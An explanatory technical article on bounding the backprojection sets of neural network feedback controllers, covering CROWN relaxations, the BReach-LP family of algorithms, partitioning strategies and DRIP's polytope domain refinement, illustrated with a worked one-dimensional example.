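# Combining forward and backward analysis to bound the backprojection sets of neural network controllers

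## Backprojection sets and why bounding them needs a set of controller inputs

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system whose control input comes from a neural network. At each time step, the network takes in the system's state, such as a drone's position and velocity, and outputs a command. The physical system, called the plant, then moves to its next state. Researchers have trained such controllers for walking robots, quadrotors and robot arms. But training alone does not guarantee safety, and a network that does well in tests may still respond badly to a small change in its input.

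Reachability analysis aims to supply the guarantee by computing with whole sets of states instead of single trajectories. Forward analysis starts from the system's possible initial states and computes where it can be later. Backward analysis starts from a region, usually an obstacle, and computes the region's *backprojection set*, which is the set of states that lead into it. A system that starts outside the backprojection sets for one step, two steps and so on up to some horizon will not be in the obstacle at any of those steps.

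Computing these sets exactly is generally intractable when the controller is a neural network, so practical methods compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the true one. Such a method must first assume a set of states over which to approximate the network. Assuming a larger set than necessary makes the resulting bound loose, and most work on tightening backprojection bounds tries to find a tighter set of states.

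### The loop and its sets

The basic setting is a linear plant in discrete time:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)) + c

Here x is the state vector, π is the network, and the matrices A and B and the vector c are known. The control input u = π(x) must lie in a set U of admissible controls, such as the limits of a motor. The region whose predecessors one wants is the target set T. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, set out two notions of "predecessor" for such loops:

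- The **backreachable set** R contains every state x for which *some* u in U puts A x + B u + c inside T. The network plays no part in this definition.
- The **backprojection set** P contains every state x for which the network's own output does so, that is, for which A x + B π(x) + c lies in T.

Since the network's output is one of the admissible controls, P lies inside R. Backprojection sets for more steps are defined recursively, so the two-step set contains the states that the loop moves into the one-step set, and so on.

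Terminology still varies between papers. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses "backward reachable set" for the states that the actual network drives to the target, for which the older term is "backprojection set". It also separates a "may" version of that set, which it over-approximates, from a "must" version, which it under-approximates.

The following one-dimensional example, used throughout, can be solved by hand. The plant is x(t+1) = x + u. The controller has a single neuron, u = −0.5 ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) is the most common nonlinearity in neural networks. The control limits are [−2, 2] and the target is [−0.5, 0.5].

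The strongest control can push a state into the target from a distance of at most 2 on either side, so the backreachable set is R = [−2.5, 2.5].

The true backprojection set P follows from the two branches of the ReLU. If x ≤ 0, the controller outputs zero and the state does not change, so the next state is in the target only if x was already there, between −0.5 and 0. If x > 0, the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which is at most 0.5 exactly when x ≤ 1. So P = [−0.5, 1], which is 1.5 wide, while the backreachable set, which ignores the network, is 5 wide.

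### Why an obstacle calls for an outer bound

Whether an approximation of P should lie inside P or contain it depends on whether the target T is a goal or an obstacle. If T is a goal, every state in the computed set should be certain to reach it, so the set should lie inside P. If T is an obstacle, missing a single state could lead to a collision, so the computed set must contain all of P. Such a set is called an over-approximation, or outer bound. If none of the outer bounds for steps 1 to τ intersects the set of initial states, the system is safe over those τ steps.

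Forward analysis does not have this asymmetry. An outer bound on the forward reachable set, the states that the system can occupy at a given time, works for both purposes because if the bound fits inside the goal or misses the obstacle, the true set does too. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* likewise reports that over-approximation is sound for both of the paper's forward properties but only one of its two backward properties.

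An outer bound can be larger than the true backprojection set. If it overlaps the initial states, the controller may be faulty or the bound may be too loose, and the overlap alone doesn't show which. Although a loose bound never leads to an unsafe system being certified, tightness matters because a loose bound can prevent the certification of a safe system.

### Where backward analysis succeeds and forward analysis fails

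Forward analysis is more mature and usually faster, but *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) makes the case for backward analysis with the example of a ground robot moving in a plane. The state is the robot's position and the control is its velocity. The obstacle is a square two units wide, centred at the origin. A network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each imitates a hand-written vector field that flows around the square, passing above it from positions above the horizontal axis and below it from positions below the axis.

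In the easy version, the robot starts in a small box to the left of the obstacle and entirely above the axis. All trajectories pass over the obstacle, and the forward sets bound them tightly enough for forward analysis to certify safety. Rober and colleagues then moved the starting box down so that it straddled the axis, which means some trajectories pass over the obstacle and others under it. The forward method represents the possible positions at each time by one convex box, and a convex set that contains a point above the obstacle and a point below it also contains every point on the line between them. The boxes therefore cover the gap between the two groups of trajectories, including the obstacle, and the analysis cannot rule out a collision even though no trajectory comes near one.

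Backward analysis starts from the square obstacle. Because the network steers away from the obstacle, few states lead into it, and the outer bounds over nine steps stay close to it and never touch the starting box. The backward computation certified the robot as safe in 2.35 seconds, after the forward computation had failed to do so in 0.5 seconds.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, a follow-up by Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), points out that cutting the starting box in two would fix the forward method only if the cut ran exactly along the boundary where the trained network switches from one side to the other. The network learns that boundary in training, so it can't be found from the design. The example does favor backward analysis, because the controller avoids the obstacle well and the true backprojection sets are therefore small. But this is also the most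 important case in practice, since a controller has to mostly work to be worth certifying.

### Why the network does not run in reverse

For a plant without a neural network, switching from forward to backward analysis requires little more than a change of variables. The analogous approach for a network would start from the control values that lead to the obstacle and propagate them backward through the layers to find the states that produce them.

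Two features of ordinary networks prevent this, as Everett and colleagues explained in the 2021 paper. First, a ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so an output of zero could have come from any input less than or equal to zero. In the running example, we can infer only that x ≤ 0 from the control u = 0. Sets with such unbounded pieces soon cover everything after a few layers. Second, the weight matrices may not be invertible, so replacing the ReLU with an invertible activation does not solve the problem. The matrices can be singular, and often they are not square. For example, a network that maps a two-dimensional state to one control value must lose a dimension along the way.

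Some architectures are invertible by design, and some training procedures encourage invertibility, but relying on them would rule out most existing controllers. Current methods instead approximate the network in its normal direction, from state to control, by something simple enough to solve for the state.

### CROWN and the ReLU triangle

The approximation usually comes from CROWN, an algorithm that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed to check whether small changes to an image can alter a classifier's verdict. Given a box of inputs, CROWN produces two affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) that enclose the network's output everywhere in that box:

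Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α  for every x in the box

Replacing a nonlinear function with simple upper and lower bounds is called *relaxation*, and the set on which the bounds hold is the *relaxation domain*.

The construction starts with a single neuron. Suppose that the value y entering a ReLU can range from l to u over the domain. If l ≥ 0 the neuron simply passes y on, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs zero; in both cases it is already linear and needs no approximation. The interesting neurons are those with l < 0 < u. Plot the input horizontally and the output vertically. The graph runs flat along the axis from l to 0 and then climbs at 45 degrees to the point (u, u). Now draw the chord from (l, 0) straight to (u, u). The graph and the chord enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Three inequalities describe it for the output z:

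z ≥ 0,  z ≥ y,  z ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l)

The triangle comes from Ehlers (2017), *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. It is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) points out that the upper side is a chord joining two points of the graph, so every convex region containing the graph must also contain the chord. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves more generally that the best convex relaxation of one neuron over an interval is the convex hull of its graph.

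CROWN keeps the chord as the upper line but needs a single lower line, so it uses z ≥ a·y for some slope a between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues set a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

To bound a whole network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the input x remains. The sign of each coefficient determines which line to use, so the upper bound of an output 3z₁ − 2z₂ uses the upper line for z₁ and the lower line for z₂. The limits l and u for each hidden neuron, called intermediate bounds, come from running the same procedure on the part of the network before that neuron. For m layers of n neurons, the total number of operations grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues still handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, and the controllers in this literature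 often have only ten or twenty.

Keeping the bounds as functions of x gives a tighter result than reducing them to a range of possible outputs. A range would allow the most extreme controls at every state, including states where the network does not produce them. Everett and colleagues compared the two in forward analysis of a double integrator, a standard test system with a position and a velocity. The error, measured as excess area relative to the tightest box around sampled states, was 654,556 with the range and 1,590 with the affine bounds.

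The whole construction depends on l and u, which depend on the domain. The triangle has area |l|u/2, so halving both limits quarters the area, and the triangle vanishes once the interval no longer straddles zero. For a fixed interval, improving the relaxation of individual neurons can gain little. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes the resulting limit on bound quality as intrinsic to the triangle. Tighter bounds then require either a smaller domain or a description of the network that takes more computation, such as one that treats several neurons jointly or encodes each ReLU exactly.

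A domain that is too small does not work either, because the bounds are false outside it. For example, the chord for the interval [−0.5, 1] equals 2 at y = 2.5, where the ReLU equals 2.5, so the chord is no longer an upper bound.

### BReach-LP, the baseline

BReach-LP, which Rober, Everett and How introduced in the paper with the ground robot, combines these pieces into an outer bound on the one-step backprojection set. It relies on linear programs, which are quick-to-solve optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. The procedure has three steps.

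1. **Box the backreachable set.** Ignore the network. For each coordinate of the state, find the largest and smallest value it can take subject to u lying in U and A x + B u + c lying in T. These are two linear programs per state dimension, and the results are the sides of a box that contains R.
2. **Relax the network over that box.** Run CROWN with the box as its domain, which gives the affine bounds Φx + β and Ψx + α on the control.
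3. **Box the backprojection set.** Solve the same pair of programs for each coordinate again, but replace the control limits by Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α and keep x inside the box from step 1.

The final box contains P. Any state x in P lies in R, and therefore in the box from step 1, where CROWN's bounds hold. The network's output at x then satisfies the constraints of step 3, so x is among the candidates over which the programs maximise and minimise, and the final box must include it. The proof doesn't require inverting the network, and it works for any network that CROWN can relax.

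In the running example, step 1 returns [−2.5, 2.5]. Over that interval the chord is 0.5x + 1.25. The lower line, here and in later uses of the example, is the horizontal one, z ≥ 0. CROWN's rule would pick slope 1 because l and u are equally far from zero. Both choices are valid, but the horizontal line suits this target better. The control is −0.5 times the neuron's output, so it lies between −0.25x − 0.625 and 0, and the next state lies between 0.75x − 0.625 and x. That range intersects the target only if x ≥ −0.5 and 0.75x − 0.625 ≤ 0.5, which means x ≤ 1.5.

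BReach-LP thus returns [−0.5, 1.5], while the true set is [−0.5, 1]. The left end is exact, but the right end is 0.5 too high. A state at 1.4 is safe for this step because the loop moves it to 0.7, but it lies inside the bound, so we cannot use the bound to certify it as safe.

### Many steps and the wrapping effect

To go further back, BReach-LP uses the box it just computed as the new target and repeats the procedure. This is *concrete* analysis, which bounds one step at a time and keeps only the resulting set. Any slack in one box therefore becomes part of the next target.

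In the running example, the second step inherits error from the first. The true two-step set is [−0.5, 2]. The backreachable set of the one-step estimate [−0.5, 1.5] is [−2.5, 3.5], and the same calculation as before puts the right end of the new bound at about 3.15. The excess has grown from 0.5 to 1.15. Starting from the exact one-step set would have put the right end at about 2.31, so most of the new excess comes from the error in the one-step estimate.

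In more than one dimension, the shape of the box introduces further error. Suppose a plant only rotates the plane by 45 degrees at each step. The true set keeps the same area, but a square turned by 45 degrees needs an axis-aligned bounding box of twice its area. If the next step rotates that box, the estimate doubles again, and after four steps it is sixteen times too large. Reachability researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. Each step wraps the set in a simple shape, and the next step transforms that whole shape, including the excess area.

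On the double integrator, Rober and colleagues found that the excess area of BReach-LP's final box was about 22 times the area of the tightest rectangle around the true set, which they estimated by simulation. *Symbolic* analysis, which encodes several steps in one optimisation problem, avoids some of this growth, but the problems are larger and relaxing the network still adds error at every step.

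### The circular difficulty

That relaxation error depends on the domain. BReach-LP's domain is the backreachable set, which depends on the strength of the actuators and has little to do with the network under study. If the running example had the same controller but a stronger motor, with limits [−5, 5] instead of [−2, 2], the true backprojection set would still be [−0.5, 1], because the network would issue the same commands. But the backreachable set would grow to [−5.5, 5.5], the triangle would grow with it, and the right end of BReach-LP's bound would move from 1.5 to 2.5. Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, identify this as a major cause of loose bounds, because the backreachable set is often large, which loosens the relaxation and the resulting estimate.

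Now suppose the domain is the true set [−0.5, 1]. The chord becomes (2/3)x + 1/3, and the next state is at least (2/3)x − 1/6. Requiring this to be at most 0.5 gives x ≤ 1, so the bound is [−0.5, 1], which matches the true set exactly. A network with many neurons would generally still leave some gap between the bound and the true set, but no smaller single domain could safely replace the true set.

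Choosing a domain that is too small is worse than choosing one that is too large. If one relaxed the network over [−0.5, 0.5] and searched only there, the computed set would omit states such as 0.8, which the loop moves to 0.4, inside the target, and the result would be a false certificate. One must therefore prove that the domain contains the backprojection set, or at least every part of it that the system can occupy.

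So a tight bound on the backprojection set needs a small domain, and the best domain is the backprojection set itself, which is unknown. But every valid outer bound is also a valid domain. BReach-LP reduced an interval of width 5 to [−0.5, 1.5], which has width 2 and is proven to contain the true set, so the next relaxation can use this smaller interval as its domain.

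## Reusing earlier backward estimates and partitioning the domain

Rober and colleagues already reused backward estimates this way in the paper that introduced BReach-LP. Their second algorithm, ReBReach-LP, first runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon, then goes through the resulting boxes again and relaxes the network over each box instead of over the backreachable set. Unlike BReach-LP, it also keeps a state in the estimate only if some path from that state runs through all the later boxes and ends in the target.

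### The second pass of ReBReach-LP

Let E₁, E₂ and so on be BReach-LP's boxes around the one-step set, the two-step set and so on, and let E₀ be the target T. Running CROWN over a box Eᵢ gives affine control bounds with coefficients Φᵢ, βᵢ, Ψᵢ and αᵢ, which hold everywhere in that box. To bound the k-step set again, ReBReach-LP solves linear programs over a whole path xₖ, xₖ₋₁, …, x₀, where the subscript counts the steps left before the target. For every i from k down to 1, the path must satisfy

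- xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ
- Φᵢxᵢ + βᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ Ψᵢxᵢ + αᵢ
- xᵢ₋₁ = A xᵢ + B uᵢ + c

and it must end with x₀ in T. For each coordinate of xₖ, one program finds the largest value on any such path and another finds the smallest. These values are the sides of the new box.

The new box still contains the whole true k-step set. When the network drives the system from any state in that set, each state along the path lies in the true backprojection set for the number of steps remaining, and therefore in the corresponding box. CROWN's bounds hold in that box, so the network's command satisfies them. The path therefore meets every constraint, and the programs cannot exclude its starting point. The new box is also never larger than the old one, because xₖ must lie in Eₖ.

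In the running example, BReach-LP's boxes are E₁ = [−0.5, 1.5] and E₂ = [−0.5, 3.15], while the true two-step set ends at 2. Relaxing the network again over E₁ gives a lower bound of 0.625x − 0.1875 on the next state, so only states up to 1.1 can reach the target in one step. Over E₂, the lower bound is about 0.569x − 0.216, which must be at most 1.1, so x ≤ 2.31. This reduces the overestimate at the right end from 1.15 to 0.31.

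Most of that gain comes from the path requirement. If we relaxed the network over E₂ but let the path end anywhere in E₁, as BReach-LP does, the right end would move only to 3.02.

The second pass begins with the two-step set, so it leaves the one-step box unchanged. In the example, E₁ still ends at 1.5, although the new relaxation would allow it to end at 1.1.

On the double integrator, ReBReach-LP reduced the error in the final set from 21.96 to 2.74. The paper's figure of "up to 88%" less conservativeness comes from this result. Rober and colleagues attribute the gain to the path constraints and partitioning together, without separating their effects. The run time rose from 1.35 to 3.38 seconds. With n state dimensions, r cells and τ steps, BReach-LP solves 2nrτ linear programs and ReBReach-LP solves 2nr(2τ − 1), a little under twice as many. The programs in the second pass are also larger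 because each covers all the steps to the target.

In the same paper, Rober and colleagues tested whether the tighter bound would wrongly certify an unsafe controller. They deliberately introduced a fault by retraining the ground robot's network with data that sent the robot toward the obstacle from states along one diagonal. The robot then hit the obstacle after six seconds. ReBReach-LP's fifth and sixth sets overlapped the starting box, so the algorithm correctly did not certify the controller as safe.

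### HyBReach-LP: the same constraints in one pass

ReBReach-LP computes a loose box for every step before it tightens any of them. But the one-step box is already available when the computation reaches the two-step set, so the path constraints could use it then. HyBReach-LP, which Rober and colleagues introduced in the follow-up paper, does this by combining the path constraints from ReBReach-LP with the single backward pass from BReach-LP.

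At each new step, HyBReach-LP computes a box around the backreachable set of the latest estimate and relaxes the network over that box. It then solves the path programs, using the relaxations stored for the steps nearer the target. It relaxes the network over the new estimate and stores this relaxation for use at the next step. The number of linear programs is again 2nrτ.

The disadvantage is that the relaxation for the current step again covers the backreachable set. In the running example, this puts the right end of the two-step set at 2.58, between the results of the two older algorithms. The double integrator shows the same order:

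| Algorithm | Right end in the example (true value 2) | Final error, double integrator | Run time | Run time with faster solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 3.15 | 24.5 | 1.54 s | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 2.58 | 4.68 | 2.24 s | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.31 | 2.97 | 3.41 s | 1.43 s |

The last column includes two changes that reduce the time spent on linear programs. Disciplined parametric programming, a feature of the optimisation software, speeds up solving many programs of the same form. SkipLP leaves out any program whose answer could not enlarge the box. With both changes, HyBReach-LP takes no longer than BReach-LP and has less than a fifth of the error. Rober and colleagues therefore made it their default, although ReBReach-LP is still the tightest of the three and takes only about 0.6 seconds more.

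### Cutting the backreachable set into cells

All three algorithms can also tighten the relaxation by partitioning its domain. They cut the box around the backreachable set into cells, relax the network and compute a bound for each cell, and join the bounds. The joined set is still an outer bound as long as the cells cover the whole box, because every state in the backprojection set lies in at least one cell.

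In the running example, a single cut of [−2.5, 2.5] at zero makes the one-step bound exact, because the ReLU is linear on each side of the cut and neither cell needs any approximation. The left cell contributes [−0.5, 0] and the right cell [0, 1], and their union is the true set. But a network with many neurons changes slope along many lines, and a small number of straight cuts can't follow all of them.

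The simplest way to partition the domain is with a uniform grid. With m intervals per dimension and n dimensions, the grid has mⁿ cells, and each cell requires a run of CROWN and up to 2n linear programs per time step. Five intervals per dimension give 25 cells for a two-dimensional system but 15,625 for a six-dimensional one, which require up to 187,500 linear programs per step. Many of these cells are so far from the backprojection set that refining them cannot change the computed bound.

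*Guided partitioning*, which the follow-up paper introduced with HyBReach-LP, spends a fixed budget of cells where the bound is loosest:

1. Draw random states from the backreachable set and simulate them. Draw a rectangle Q around those that reach the target.
2. Choose the cell that extends furthest from Q. If it contains any of those states, cut it so that they all stay on one side. Otherwise cut it in half.
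3. Check whether any state in each new cell can satisfy the path constraints. If none can, or if the cell is already very small, stop cutting it.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no cell is worth cutting.

Refining the inside of Q is unnecessary, because any box that contains the true set must also contain Q. The random samples affect only where the cuts go. Unlucky samples can waste cells, but the cells still cover the backreachable set, so the guarantee does not depend on the simulation.

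On the double integrator, guided partitioning took about 2 seconds to reach the method's lowest achievable error, which a uniform 12 × 12 grid had not reached after 5 seconds. For the ground robot, HyBReach-LP with 12 guided cells certified safety in 2.0 seconds, compared with 2.35 seconds for BReach-LP with a 4 × 4 grid.

The difference was much greater in six dimensions. Rober and colleagues modelled a quadrotor as three double integrators, one for each direction of motion, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to steer it around an obstacle. Five intervals per dimension was the coarsest uniform grid that could certify safety. They then ran an ablation, a test that adds components one at a time to measure what each contributes:

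| Configuration of HyBReach-LP | Run time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 3,796 s |
| With disciplined parametric programming | 2,064 s |
| With SkipLP as well | 1,365 s |
| With guided cells in place of the grid | 28 s |

The guided version had a budget of 750 cells, about a twentieth of the number in the grid. All four configurations use HyBReach-LP's constraints, so the ablation measures the effects of the solver changes and the partitioning, but not the benefit of merging the two older algorithms. The path constraints had little effect here because the one-step estimate lay entirely inside the obstacle. This means that no state outside the obstacle can enter it in one step or later, so the computation could have stopped after the first step.

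### Why more cells eventually stop helping

Guided partitioning's lowest error on the double integrator was not zero, and even a uniform grid of 100 × 100 cells did no better. The follow-up paper attributed the remaining error to the estimates being axis-aligned boxes, since a path can run through the corners of the boxes without ever passing through the true backprojection sets.

But the shape of the boxes explains only part of the error. Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, replaced the boxes with rotated rectangles that fit the true sets more closely, and the error still levelled off above zero. The rest comes from the relaxations for the later steps of the path. When HyBReach-LP bounds the two-step set, the cells tighten the relaxation for the first move. For the second move, the state could be anywhere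 in the one-step estimate, and a linear program cannot switch between the bounds for different cells, so it has to use one pair of affine bounds that holds over the entire estimate. Cutting the backreachable set more finely does not tighten that pair.

The proposed remedy is to partition the target set as well. The HyBReach-LP+ algorithm divides the obstacle into pieces, runs the whole backward analysis separately for each piece, and joins the results at the end. A smaller piece has smaller backprojection sets at every step, so a single pair of affine bounds fits each set better.

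Partitioning only the target performed worst of the schemes in the experiments, because the backreachable set hardly shrinks. In the running example, replacing the target [−0.5, 0.5] with its right half [0, 0.5] reduces the width of the backreachable set only from 5 to 4.5. The motor can still push the state by 2 in either direction, however small the target is. HyBReach-LP+ therefore also applies guided partitioning to the backreachable set of each piece of the target.

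With q target pieces and r cells for each, the number of linear programs is 2nqrτ, so a fixed number of programs can be divided between the two kinds of partitioning. Rober and colleagues compared 144 guided cells for an undivided target with nine guided cells for each piece of a 4 × 4 target division, which also total 144. The undivided version stayed at its error floor, while the error of the mixed version approached zero. Across the configurations they tested, averaged over five targets and measured five steps back, combining the two kinds of partitioning reduced the error nearly tenfold for the same computation time.

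These results come from the two-dimensional double integrator. The target was divided into a uniform grid, so the number of pieces again grows exponentially with dimension. Four intervals per dimension would produce 4,096 target pieces for the quadrotor, each requiring its own backward analysis. The paper mentions, but does not test, a guided scheme for dividing the target, which might avoid this growth.

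### What "hybrid" means in these names

In HyBReach-LP, "hybrid" refers to combining two backward algorithms, BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, but in "hybrid partitioning" and HyBReach-LP+ it refers to splitting both the target set and the backreachable set. Neither method computes a forward reachable set from the system's initial states, which are used only at the end, to check whether they overlap the estimates. CROWN does work forward through the network, from state to control, and guided partitioning simulates some trajectories, but both start from candidate predecessors of the obstacle.

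Related work also uses "hybrid" in other senses. In its treatment of nonlinear plants, the follow-up paper uses "hybrid-symbolic" for a mixture of concrete and symbolic steps. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) represents ReLU networks exactly using hybrid zonotopes, which describe sets with both continuous and binary variables. The name BReach-LP has also broadened. Rober's MIT thesis, *BReach-LP* (2023), uses it for a family of four variants and proves each of them sound.

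### The domain still starts with the control limits

Everett and colleagues, who developed DRIP, found that all these methods are limited by starting from the backreachable set. HyBReach-LP uses that set again at every time step. ReBReach-LP moves to a smaller domain only in its second pass, and the boxes it uses there still come from relaxations over backreachable sets.

Partitioning can compensate for a large domain, but only by using more cells. With the stronger motor considered earlier, the cells would have to cover an interval 11 wide to find a set only 1.5 wide. Guided partitioning discards the irrelevant parts sooner than a grid does, but it must still examine them. None of these algorithms relaxes the network again over an improved one-step estimate to improve that same estimate further.

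## DRIP: shrinking the domain repeatedly and describing it with polytopes

Everett and colleagues added this missing loop in DRIP (Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes), which relaxes the network over the latest one-step estimate, computes a tighter estimate, and repeats. DRIP also describes its estimates with polytopes, which are bounded regions with flat sides that can slant in any direction, whereas BReach-LP and its successors put every estimate in an axis-aligned box.

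### The refinement loop

A polytope can be written as a list of linear inequalities, one for each flat side, or *facet*. DRIP takes the target in this form, T = {x : Hx ≤ d}. For the running example's target, [−0.5, 0.5], the two rows of Hx ≤ d are x ≤ 0.5 and −x ≤ 0.5. Writing x⁺ for the state that follows x, the algorithm for one time step is:

1. **Choose a first domain.** Compute a box around the backreachable set, as BReach-LP does, and call it D.
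2. **Relax the closed loop over D.** Run CROWN on the network and the plant together. For each facet of the target, CROWN returns an affine function of x that is a lower bound on the corresponding row of Hx⁺. Stacked together, these functions give Mx + q ≤ Hx⁺ for every x in D.
3. **Cut the domain.** Keep only the states in D that satisfy Mx + q ≤ d. They form the new D.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** for a fixed number of passes, or until the volume of D hardly shrinks.

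The cut removes a state when even the lower bound on its next position lies beyond one of the target's facets. To make the cut, DRIP only appends the new inequalities to the list that describes D, so this step requires no linear program.

To go back several time steps, DRIP uses the final D as the target for the next step and starts again from that target's backreachable set. This is concrete analysis and does not use the path constraints of ReBReach-LP.

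### Why the loop never loses a state

The guarantee follows from a short lemma. Suppose that D contains the whole backprojection set P, and take any state x in P. Since x is in D, CROWN's bounds hold there, so Mx + q ≤ Hx⁺. Since the network drives x into the target, Hx⁺ ≤ d. Therefore Mx + q ≤ d, so x is also in the new domain. This holds for every x in P, so the new domain contains all of P and the next pass can start from it.

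The successive domains are therefore nested:

D₀ ⊇ D₁ ⊇ D₂ ⊇ … ⊇ P

We can stop after any pass and still have a valid outer bound. Each domain lies inside the previous one because we intersect the new inequalities with the old domain. The new inequalities alone would also give a valid outer bound, but it might extend outside the old domain, because CROWN recomputes its lower lines for each domain and the new lines can be worse in some directions.

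The lemma requires the first domain to contain P. The backreachable set contains P if the network's commands stay within the control limits, which Everett and colleagues assume. An ordinary network ends in a linear layer, so its architecture doesn't prevent very large commands far from the training data. If such a command led into the obstacle, the first domain could miss the state that produced it, and no later pass would recover that state. One can prevent this by adding a few ReLUs to the end of the network to clip its output to the limits.

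*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* describes DRIP as removing the need for control limits. DRIP's published algorithm still uses them for its first domain, but any other set known to contain P would work. DRiPy, the FABRIC paper's extension of the loop to nonlinear plants, starts from the system's operating region.

### The running example, pass by pass

In the running example, the first pass repeats BReach-LP's calculation. The later passes use the same formulas on smaller intervals:

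| Pass | Domain | Lower bound on the next state | New right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2.5, 2.5] | 0.75x − 0.625 | 1.5 |
| 2 | [−0.5, 1.5] | 0.625x − 0.1875 | 1.1 |
| 3 | [−0.5, 1.1] | 0.656x − 0.172 | 1.024 |
| 4 | [−0.5, 1.024] | 0.664x − 0.168 | 1.006 |

The true set is [−0.5, 1]. The left end is exact after one pass because the constraint z ≥ 0 implies the next state is at most x, so no state below −0.5 can reach the target.

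If the domain is [−0.5, r], the next pass moves the right end to (3r + 1)/(2r + 2), which divides the excess r − 1 by 2(r + 1). This divisor is greater than 4 when r is greater than 1, so every pass after the first removes more than three quarters of the remaining excess.

With the refinement, the strength of the motor also has almost no effect on the bound. With control limits of [−100, 100], BReach-LP would put the right end at 34.2, and the next two passes bring it down to 1.47 and then 1.10. Once the left end is exact, the rule cannot return a value above 1.5, however large r is.

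### When the loop reaches the true set

The right end keeps moving because the chord meets the ReLU at both ends of the domain. In the second pass, the right end is x = 1.5, where the chord and the ReLU both equal 1.5. The relaxed loop therefore moves this state to 0.75, as the real loop does. That is outside the target, so the cut must remove the state. The same happens at every right end r greater than 1, since the real loop moves r to 0.5r, which is above 0.5. The sequence can only settle at a state that the real loop moves into the target, so it converges to 1.

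This argument needs suitable lower lines as well as the chord. In this example, CROWN's rule would choose a lower line of slope 1 on every pass. That line, z ≥ x, implies only that the next state is at most 0.5x, which excludes only states below −1. The right end would still approach 1, but the left end would stay at −1, although the true set ends at −0.5. At x = −1 the ReLU outputs 0 but the line allows −1, so the relaxed loop can move the state to −0.5, inside the target, while the real loop leaves it at −1. Keeping both lower sides of the triangle, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, avoids this and gives the results in the table.

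For larger networks, even the full triangle does not guarantee convergence to the true set. The triangle is exact only where the neuron's input equals one of its limits, l or u. With a one-dimensional state, every neuron in the first layer reaches its limits at the ends of the interval. But a neuron in the second layer may reach its limits in the middle of the interval, or never, because l and u are only bounds on its input.

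With two state dimensions, the triangles can be inexact at the corners of the domain even in the first layer. For example, if the domain is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] and two neurons have inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, both inputs range from −2 to 2. At the corner (1, 1), the first neuron's input is at its upper limit, so its triangle is exact. The second neuron's input is 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but the chord allows 1. At (1, −1), the second neuron's triangle is exact and the first's is not. No corner is exact for both neurons, so the loop may be unable to cut off a corner even if the real system never moves from there into the target.

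The nested domains always shrink toward some limit, but that limit may be larger than P. It must be larger if P is not convex, because a set defined by linear inequalities is convex. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) note in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* that the tightest convex set containing a network's preimage is the preimage's convex hull. Everett and colleagues proved that the sequence is nested but left its convergence to future work.

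### Taking the facets from the target

A box can fit poorly even when the relaxation is perfect. Consider the double integrator with position p, velocity v and a control that is always zero. At each step the velocity stays the same and the position increases by v. The target contains positions from 4.5 to 5 and velocities from −0.25 to 0.25, so its area is 0.25.

A state enters this target in one step if v is between −0.25 and 0.25 and p + v is between 4.5 and 5. These states form a parallelogram, since a state with a higher velocity has to start further back. Its area is still 0.25, but the smallest box around it is 1 wide and 0.5 high, which is twice that area. To enter the target in five steps, a state needs p + 5v between 4.5 and 5, with the same limits on v. The parallelogram is now so slanted that the smallest box around it has six times its area.

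DRIP avoids this error by bounding the next state in the directions of the target's facets. In this example, the target's limits on position become limits on p + v, and the resulting polytope is exactly the parallelogram. This also solves the common problem of choosing which way a polytope's sides should face, because the directions come from the target and the closed-loop dynamics convert them into the right directions for the earlier state.

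Relaxing the network and plant together can also make terms cancel. If one facet limits the difference between two components of the next state, and the same neuron contributes equally to both, the neuron drops out of the difference and its relaxation introduces no error. BReach-LP instead bounds each control separately, so the neuron can take its lowest value in one control and its highest in the other.

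DRIP's closed form loses some precision because it derives the inequality for each facet separately. DRIP therefore keeps a state even if one control satisfies the first facet and only a different control satisfies the second, whereas BReach-LP's linear programs require a single control that satisfies every facet. But BReach-LP then encloses the result in a box, which can loosen the bound far more than requiring a single control tightens it.

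### Relaxing the network over a polytope

Once the estimate is a polytope, the next pass has to relax the network over it. For each neuron, CROWN needs the smallest and largest values of an affine function over the domain. These are easy to find over a box, because the sign of each coefficient determines which end of the interval to use. The obvious way to find them over a general polytope is to solve a linear program for each value. Earlier methods instead put a box around the polytope and relaxed the network over the box.

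Every point x in a bounded polytope is a weighted average of the polytope's vertices, x = Vs, where the columns of V are the vertices and the weights in s are non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all such weight vectors is a simplex. Multiplying by V is linear, so DRIP adds it to the front of the network as an extra layer, which takes s as input.

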